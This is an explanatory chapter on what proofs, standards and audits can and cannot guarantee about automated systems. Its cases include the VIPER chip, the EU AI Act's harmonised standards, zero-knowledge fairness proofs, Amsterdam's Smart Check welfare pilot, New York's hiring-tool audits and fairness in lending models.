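An analysis of the whole system can help engineers decide which components to verify and which assumptions to check afterwards. The Volvo that Uber used came with an emergency braking system, and a proof that this system worked could have removed a known cause of accidents. The proof would not have helped Herzberg, because Uber had set the car to turn off Volvo's system whenever Uber's software was driving.

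## Certifying the product

Most buyers never see the proof behind a product and have to rely on what the seller or an assessor claims was proved. In the late 1980s several companies sold VIPER, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as aircraft and medical instruments, where a computer fault could kill people. The claim that its design had a mathematical proof led to a lawsuit.

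### A chip sold as proved

*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) quotes a 1988 advertisement for VIPER that promised a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains that the designers meant to build this proof by describing the chip at four levels. Level A gave the result of each instruction, level B broke the instructions into steps, level C described the main components, and level D set out the individual logic gates in enough detail to manufacture them. Proving that each level matched the one above it would prove that the gates carried out the instructions.

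The project's leader, John Cullyer, took three weeks to prove by hand that level B matched level A. In *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987), Avra Cohn repeated this proof with software that checked every step. The new proof took six months and more than a million inferences, and it exposed mistakes in level B that Cullyer had missed. In one place, the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. The chip didn't have this fault, because the designers had created level B only for the proof.

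The rest of the chain was incomplete when the chip went on sale and was still unfinished when Brock and Hunt reviewed it for NASA.

| Levels | What researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Computer-checked proof | A link from B to the levels below |
| A to C | Partial proof of over 7 million steps | The final comparison of the two levels |
| C to D | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns covered every case |

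Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although engineers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. Their employer was developing its own verified processor, which may have given them a motive to be harsh, but Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft.

Charter Technologies, a small English company, signed a contract in 1988 to sell VIPER's software tools. Sales were poor, partly because the chip was slow and customers preferred processors they already knew. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

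### What the claim left open

In 1988 the ministry expected to use VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. In May 1991 a defence minister said that none of the ministry's safety-critical systems used it. Hansard (1991) also records him telling Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in the design. The absence of known errors is good evidence of the chip's quality, but it doesn't supply the missing steps of the proof.

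The advertisement promised a proof about the chip, but a proof can cover only a design. John Kershaw, by then VIPER's project leader, accepted this in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, because physical devices wear out and break down. The specification was also a simplified model. As an important safety feature, VIPER stops if its memory takes too long to respond, but level A contained no notion of time, so even a complete proof would not have covered that feature.

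People also disagreed about what a proof is. Brock and Hunt wanted every link in the chain to be formal. Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would then count as unproven, because mathematicians usually convince each other with shorter, less formal arguments. In 1979 three American computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, had used the same fact to attack proofs about programs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing and reusing it, which nobody does with a million lines of inferences.

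The trade press told readers that VIPER was free of design faults. MacKenzie concludes that people need a better understanding of which arguments count as proofs, for whom and in what circumstances. A clearer advertisement could have stated that a computer had checked level B against level A and that engineers had tested the gates by simulation, so that buyers would have known what to ask next.

### The European route to a CE mark

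The EU's AI Act gives companies a way to show that a high-risk system is acceptable without proving anything mathematically. Like a toy or a lift, the system will need a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. For a company that sells recruitment software, the usual route has five steps:

1. The Act sets essential requirements in general terms. They cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
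2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to work out the technical detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards.
3. The Commission reviews each published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The company follows the cited standards. The law then presumes that its software meets the requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to show otherwise.
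5. The company carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Recruitment software needs no outside assessor, but some other products do.

The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the Act's text as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page. If a standard dealt with bias in the training data but not in the finished model, following it would create no presumption about the model.

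Companies may demonstrate compliance without following the standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that this is so much harder that the voluntary standards become almost compulsory. They also observe that private organisations write the standards and check products against them, while the EU institutions only approve and supervise this work.

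### The position in late 2026

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the standards were late. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts.

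The Commission wanted the dates to depend on whether the standards were ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. A company already selling a system by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new rules, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

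Of the main standards for high-risk systems, only EN 18286, on quality management, had come out by July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standards on risk, bias, datasets, cybersecurity, logging, transparency and human oversight as still in development. The risk standard was open for public comment until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the German standards body DIN. The bias standard, prEN 18283, is also still a draft, as "pr" indicates, and its German edition is dated November 2026.

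To speed up their work, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft without a final vote if it wins approval at the public enquiry, and leave any comments for the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Other steps still take time. JTC 21 finished its draft of the risk standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but DIN did not open the public enquiry in Germany until September 2026.

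The description of the bias standard in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains a choice about values. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". For recruitment software, the provider is the company that makes it and the deployer is the employer that uses it. A job applicant may object to bias that neither thought to rule out, and some of that bias may be illegal.

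The 2026 regulation makes bias easier to measure. Companies often need to know people's ethnicity or health to compare error rates between groups, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. A new Article 4a allows more companies to use it where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, though it doesn't require any company to look for bias. Companies that use the information have to show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the information once they have corrected the bias.

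### A certified organisation and a proved model

EN 18286 is about the organisation that provides an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life that helps companies comply with Article 17 of the Act. That article requires written procedures for tasks such as testing, managing data, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission asked for a new standard because an existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions.

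Suppose two companies sell recruitment software. One won't release a model if its selection rates for men and women differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the other allows 15 points. Both write down their limit, test every version against it and keep the results. Both could satisfy Article 17, because it sets no limit on the gap. A mathematical guarantee that the gap is below 10 points would distinguish the two products, but it would not show how either company handles complaints.

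A retrained model needs a new proof, but the same management system can cover every new version. Under that system, a company can also assign somebody to notice when a proof has expired. Nancy Leveson considers this kind of organisational control essential to safety. Companies that follow EN 18286 gain the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal, so a buyer who relies on the standard should look for the citation.

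Some standards call for proofs. In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. To reach the highest class, a system needed a mathematical proof that its design matched a formal model of security. Critics soon disputed whether the model captured what security means. In April 1991 Britain's defence ministry issued a standard that called for formal proofs about the software most critical to safety. Under the standard, the kind of argument found in scientific papers gave less assurance.

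For AI, the clearest example is ISO/IEC 24029-2, which the standards catalogue Genorma lists as published. It describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Someone still has to decide which input changes a network must withstand. The standard is international, and using it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### Why standards stay general

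*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) follows European AI policy from ethics charters through the AI Act to the standards. Gornet analysed 436 charters and found that some principles had spread everywhere while others remained specific to certain kinds of organisation. She also interviewed members of JTC 21. She found that the people who write the standards end up making many of the choices about values, because the charters and the Act leave those choices open.

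These people are mostly technical specialists, and the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused some of them. They were also under pressure to deliver on time. Gornet concludes that the standards bodies kept the texts general to avoid hard choices about values. The standards therefore repeat the principles of the charters without turning them into anything a company can check. Large companies can afford to send teams of experts to the committees, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money.

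Gornet last updated her thesis in March 2025, so it describes drafts rather than finished standards. JTC 21 has since divided what she considered the main standard, a "trustworthiness framework", into separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, which may turn out to be more specific. But EN 18286 fits her description, since it applies to every sector and could hardly set one tolerated gap for both exam marking and border control. Gornet instead proposes standards for particular uses, which could set precise requirements.

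Greater precision would make the choices about values harder to avoid. Veale, in *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, went through the Commission's original proposal and picked out such choices in clauses that look technical:

- The clause on data mentions assumptions about what the data measure. A developer who uses school grades assumes that they reflect achievement, and one who uses past crimes has data only on the crimes that somebody observed.
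- The clause on logging requires records that help people monitor risks. Recording enough to check whether an office treats people properly could mean collecting a great deal of information about them.
- Under the clause on human oversight, somebody has to decide how unsure a system must be before it warns its user. A standard that sets the level at 80% makes a choice about values, and one that leaves the level to each company is hardly a standard.

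Even accuracy, which looks like the most technical requirement, takes judgement to apply. Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. If it is right about 98% of the majority and 68% of the minority, it makes 882 + 68 = 950 correct assessments. It would meet a requirement for 95% overall accuracy while misjudging almost a third of the minority. The final Act's wording differs from the proposal in places, but it still requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and someone has to decide what that means.

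### The case for standards

Defenders of the system reply that somebody has to supply the detail, and that legislators rarely know how to test a neural network, while standards committees include people who do. Standards bodies can also revise a text without waiting for a new law. If every company measures bias in the same way, an employer can compare products before buying. CEN-CENELEC adds that standards turn regulation into usable engineering practice and give companies legal certainty.

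The argument from expertise is strong, but it is also a reason to pay for experts from outside industry. The argument from speed looks weak so far, because the Commission first requested these standards in 2023 and the first one for high-risk systems took about three years. Comparability depends on how specific a standard is. If each company may choose its own measure of bias, two products that follow the same standard can still be impossible to compare.

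Gornet and Maxwell raise a more basic objection, that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights because violations depend on context and only a court can decide them. For instance, an employer's software might reject everyone who can't work at night, which excludes more women than men. Whether this is discrimination depends partly on whether the job requires night work. Gornet and Maxwell still see a role for standards in spreading good practice. A standard could require the employer to measure and report the difference in rejection rates between men and women, so that a rejected applicant has evidence to bring to court.

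### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Companies often refuse to let outsiders examine a model because it is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers your friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

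A bank could use the same idea to prove something about its loan model:

1. The bank commits to the model by publishing a short code, which its software calculates from the model's parameters and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the bank cannot in practice find different parameters that give the same code.
2. The bank and the auditor settle on a set of applicants and a statement, such as "the two groups' approval rates differ by at most 10 points".
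3. The bank's software turns the whole calculation into equations, from running the model on each applicant to comparing the two rates. It then produces a proof that the committed parameters satisfy them all.
4. The auditor's software checks the proof.

The check can be quick because many such systems combine the equations into polynomials and compare them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the software picks from 10³⁸ points, a false claim has at most one chance in 10³² of passing. These systems also mix in random numbers to hide the parameters.

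The auditor learns that the committed model stays within the limit for those applicants. She doesn't learn the model's parameters, and she learns the exact gap only if the statement includes it. She also doesn't learn whether the bank uses this model for its customers. To show that it does, the bank has to give each customer a separate proof that the committed model made the decision. *FairProof*, a system that Chhavi Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, produces such proofs for small neural networks and adds a certificate of individual fairness for each customer.

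### Fairwashing

A valid proof can still give a false impression. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used the word "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look as if it respects ethical values. They showed that a company could do this by publishing, as an explanation of its model, simple rules that closely imitate the model's decisions but look fairer. Zero-knowledge proofs prevent a company from lying about the calculation, but the company can still choose what to calculate.

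A bank can choose the test data so that its model passes. Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. From 5,000 past applicants in group B, the bank picks 600 whom the model approves and 400 whom it rejects, and it picks the same numbers from group A. The model then approves 60% of each group in the test, and the bank can give a valid proof that the gap in the test data is zero.

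The maker can also choose the metric. The maker of the court's program for predicting reoffending could prove that its high-risk labels were right equally often in both groups, without mentioning that among people who would not reoffend, those in one group were four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other.

An auditor can prevent the first trick by choosing the applicants herself, at random, after the bank has committed to its model. If the bank saw the test data first, it could train a model to treat those particular people equally. The auditor also has to allow for chance differences between her sample and the other applicants, which cryptography cannot remove.

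To prevent the second trick, someone other than the company has to choose the metric, as New York City does for the audits it requires of hiring software. Outsiders also need access to outcomes. ProPublica could challenge COMPAS without seeing how it worked because the scores and criminal records were available. A bank that publishes only a proof gives journalists no comparable data, although a bank with no such method might have published nothing at all. A harmonised standard could require all these safeguards, but its writers would have to name a metric, and Gornet found them avoiding that kind of choice.

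## Checking what a certified system does in use

A system can pass a fairness test on past cases and then fail it on new applicants. This happened in Amsterdam in 2023 with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city had followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI. It also let journalists examine the results, so the case is unusually well documented.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

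Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases by having an AI system, Smart Check, do the first screening instead of the caseworker. It expected to save €2.4 million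 a year.

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several fairness criteria for the original model:

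| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second row, the false positive share, because needless investigations harm people and it wanted them to burden each group equally. It thought the last row reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups.

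A weakness of this choice is that the city could have met its criterion and still treated the two groups unequally. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged only 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, it would have satisfied its criterion, but it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't merit investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

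### Removing the bias, and its return

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases merited investigation. Weighting each of the 60 by 50/60 and each of the 40 by 50/40 makes both groups count as 50 cases. Weighting the remaining 40 non-Western cases by 50/40 and the remaining 60 Western cases by 50/60 makes those groups count as 50 too, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the training data.

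On the test data, the method made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost the same, and the city went ahead with a live pilot. The table shows which applicants each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, about as before |
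| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding cases that merited investigation. The journalists' two accounts differ on some details. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023 and that the model fully replaced the old process. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center says the pilot was planned to start in March and that a person reviewed the same applications.

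The result from past cases did not carry over to new applicants. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on those cases will tend to flag too many people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

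Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. With 800 people of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The pilot was also too small to rule out a large gap. Even if the measured gap had been zero, the upper bound on the true gap from Hoeffding's inequality would have been about 10 percentage points.

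The original model already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap as a side effect. The city had not checked for bias against parents. The journalists found it by designing tests for the city to run, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing its records. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so small differences in these figures may be unreliable.

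### The clients' objections and the decision to stop

The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 and, in response to the council's comments, used fewer characteristics and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. Because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council considered it disproportionate to screen everyone by algorithm.

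Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council was too emotional about the subject ever to agree. But the council's argument about proportion doesn't depend on emotion, and no bias test could have answered it. Even with a perfectly equal false positive share, the city would still have had to decide whether it should score every applicant. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, suggests that such objections are hard to overcome with concessions. Offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly, and the people affected remained fundamentally opposed.

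Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising errors by nationality could leave migrant women worse off than either women or migrants in general. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. His staff wanted another year to improve the model, but could not rule out that it discriminated. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

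The fairness requirement helped here. Because the city had decided in advance to check for bias during the pilot, it had a reason to stop before the model had screened many more people. But applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

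### New York City's law on hiring tools

Amsterdam tested its own model, whereas New York City requires employers to have theirs tested. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

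An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The employer has to publish the result, even though most employers rent their tools from a software company. The law sets no minimum ratio.

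An audit that compares how often men and women score above the median can miss a disparity at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

In autumn 2023, 155 students looked for the audits as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. The study calls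 this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the study's questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, so the published ratios may look better than the full set. Publishing a low ratio could give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, which may cost the employer more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

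### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so audits by sex alone would have missed them.

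Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If these were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45/150 = 30% and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. If people who gave no answer resembled those who did, the figure would be 28%.

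Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. At least one auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores, which tends to make every group appear to do equally well.

### Enforcement since the state's audit

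In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. Auditors phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same material.

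Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that a hotline worker told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI, conducts bias audits under the law, so it gains from stricter enforcement. The agency agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for unreported violations, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the hotline lost most of the test calls, so having few complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

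Since then the agency has gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and a research division. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although most of the recent initiatives it highlights concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

In New York the specification failed first, because employers could decide whether the law applied to them and the required ratio often did not describe how they used the tool. Enforcers then missed even visible faults. The law made some results public, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But we can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination without knowing how many tools are in use and how those with unpublished results perform.

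### When a fairness rule leaves a group worse off

A system that always meets its fairness criterion can still harm the people the criterion was meant to protect, because its decisions change their circumstances. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) model this effect in bank lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, each applicant has a credit score and a chance of repaying. Repaying a loan raises the score, defaulting lowers it, and getting no loan leaves it unchanged.

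Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150. The expected change is 75p − 150(1 − p), which is positive if p is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 80%. The bank has 1,000 applicants:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Expected score change | Bank's expected profit per loan |
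|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 20 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 20 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 360 | 60 | −82.5 | −2.5 |

Without regulation, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 60% of group A and 20% of group B. A regulator requires equal approval rates. The cheapest way for the bank to comply is to keep lending to 60% of group A and raise its approval rate for group B to 60%, which means lending to 20 people who will probably default. Their losses outweigh everyone else's gains, and group B's average score falls.

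A regulator could instead require equal opportunity, which means approving the same share of the people who would repay in each group. The bank would then approve only the 40 best applicants in group B and, to equalise the rates, turn away 118 applicants in group A who would have repaid.

| Rule | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Average score change in group B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
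| None | 540 | 20 | +10.5 | 280 |
| Equal approval rates | 540 | 60 | −4.5 | 220 |
| Equal opportunity | 422 | 40 | +12.0 | 211 |
| Best outcome for group B | 540 | 40 | +12.0 | 270 |

In the last row, the bank follows an alternative that Liu and colleagues propose. It raises group B's average score as much as it can within a limit on lost profit. In this example, the alternative helps group B as much as equal opportunity does, without taking loans away from group A. But the bank needs to know how loans affect people's scores, which is harder to measure than an approval rate.

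Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal approval rates or equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In some cases, equal approval rates help a group while equal opportunity harms it. In their model, a bank with no fairness rule never lowers the average, provided it avoids every loan that would hurt the borrower on average. They also found that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the bank was already lending that group too little.

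The model covers one round of loans and treats a refusal as harmless. Someone who needed the loan to keep a job might disagree.

### What later studies found

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* includes the later effect of decisions in the Seldonian safety test, so a model can fail if, for instance, it would lower a group's average score. To run this test, the bank needs records of what happened to people after the old model's decisions, not only whether they repaid.

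Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the lending model to study when a fairer policy is also better for the bank. They compare policies after the first decisions have changed people's scores. Suppose a borrower at the bank's break-even point costs the bank less, on average, after getting a loan than after a refusal. Then for any policy that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy does at least as well for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. This holds when fairness means improving the worse-off group's position. When it means closing the gap between groups, the bank may also turn away good customers in the better-off group, and the result then holds only if the bank's gains outweigh that loss.

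In the example above, lending to the 20 people in group B with a 70% chance of repaying costs the bank 10 units at first. About 14 of them repay. If repaying raises their chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, those 14 bring in about 7 units in the next round, and the bank recovers its loss in the round after that. The comparison by Valdrighi and colleagues leaves out the initial loss, which may still lead a bank that needs quick profits to prefer the less fair policy.

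They also warn against treating the bank's gain as proof that borrowers gained. If the bank cares about correct predictions rather than profit, it also benefits when a borrower defaults and loses 150 credit score points, because the next refusal is easier to get right. They use real US credit scores in their experiments, but they assume how loans change those scores. Neither this study nor the 2018 one measured how a fairness rule affected actual borrowers.

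### A rule that helped kidney patients

Some of the best evidence that a formal requirement helped people comes from a simple medical formula. American laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood. A 2009 formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier.

Adults who are not yet on dialysis can usually start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant only once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the race adjustment got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and had to wait until the disease got worse, while a patient of any other race with the same blood test result qualified at once.

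In 2022 the national transplant network banned formulas that use race. Engineers try to prove that neural networks meet the same requirement, that changing only a protected attribute must not change the result. In January 2023 the network gave hospitals a year to find Black patients who would have qualified sooner without those formulas and to credit them with the lost time. By mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of credit, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system. More than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

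Some of those patients would have got a kidney anyway, and because kidneys are scarce, other people moved down the list. Removing the multiplier can also make some Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. Researchers had added it because Black participants in their studies had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function.

Still, the benefit is much easier to show than in New York. The formula fed directly into a decision, anyone could check whether it used race, and hospitals had to correct earlier decisions. A ban on using race would do less for a hiring tool with hundreds of inputs, some of which can stand in for race.

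### Checks for a deployer

An organisation that has bought a certified system should first run it alongside the existing process on every incoming case, without acting on its results. Within days, before any outcomes are known, it can compare the people assessed and the share of cases flagged with those in the certification data. If half the cases in that data merited investigation but staff normally flag 7%, the organisation should reset the cut-off and test again. The trial should also measure the existing process's errors, to show whether the new system is an improvement.

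Before putting a system into use, the deployer should write down what result would make it stop using the system, how many cases it needs to detect that result, and who has the authority to order the stop. For example, if a system wrongly flags 12% of women and 10% of men, the deployer needs about 3,800 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so a smaller pilot can reveal severe failures but can't show that the system is fair.

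Staff should review a random sample of the cases the system did not flag, because otherwise they will not see what it misses. They should calculate error rates at the cut-off actually in use, for combinations of groups and for groups the certificate left out, such as parents. Where people have not stated their sex or race, the deployer should report the range of possible results as well as a single figure. The deployer should repeat these checks whenever somebody retrains the model or changes the cut-off.

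The later effects of decisions take longer to measure, but comparing people just above and just below the cut-off can help. An applicant who scores 0.57 on a system like Smart Check is probably much like one who scores 0.55, but only the first faces an investigation. If many people just above the cut-off have fallen into debt a year later and few just below it have, the investigations probably caused the debt.

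People affected by the system will notice some faults that no metric covers, so they need a working way to report them. A deployer can test it as the Comptroller's auditors did, by phoning in a complaint and seeing where it ends up.

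## Judging what a guarantee leaves out

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check for a reason that did not depend on its error rate. Some researchers raise a similar objection to mathematical guarantees in general. They argue that fairness and several other values belong to institutions and to relationships between people, so a proof about a product cannot establish them.

### A risk tool with no racial disparity

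Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks what would follow if ProPublica had found that COMPAS's error rates were the same for Black and white defendants. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might never commit. Some legal scholars consider this unjust to every defendant, because the state is supposed to treat people as able to choose whether to obey the law. Defendants might also have no way to understand or challenge their scores. Most fairness criteria compare defendants with each other, so they can't detect a wrong that a court does to all of them equally.

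Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that asking whether a model is fair is "effectively a category error", meaning that it applies the word "fair" to the wrong kind of thing. In his view, whether a decision is fair depends on the whole process behind it, including the institution that makes it and the people it affects, and the model is only one part of that process.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Safety is a property of the whole car, but a brake that fails one time in 100 makes any car unsafe. Similarly, removing the race multiplier from a kidney formula helped thousands of patients, although the formula was only one part of the transplant system. It is too much to claim that a model is fair, but the claim that its false negative rates differ by at most two points between groups is meaningful, and an auditor can test it.

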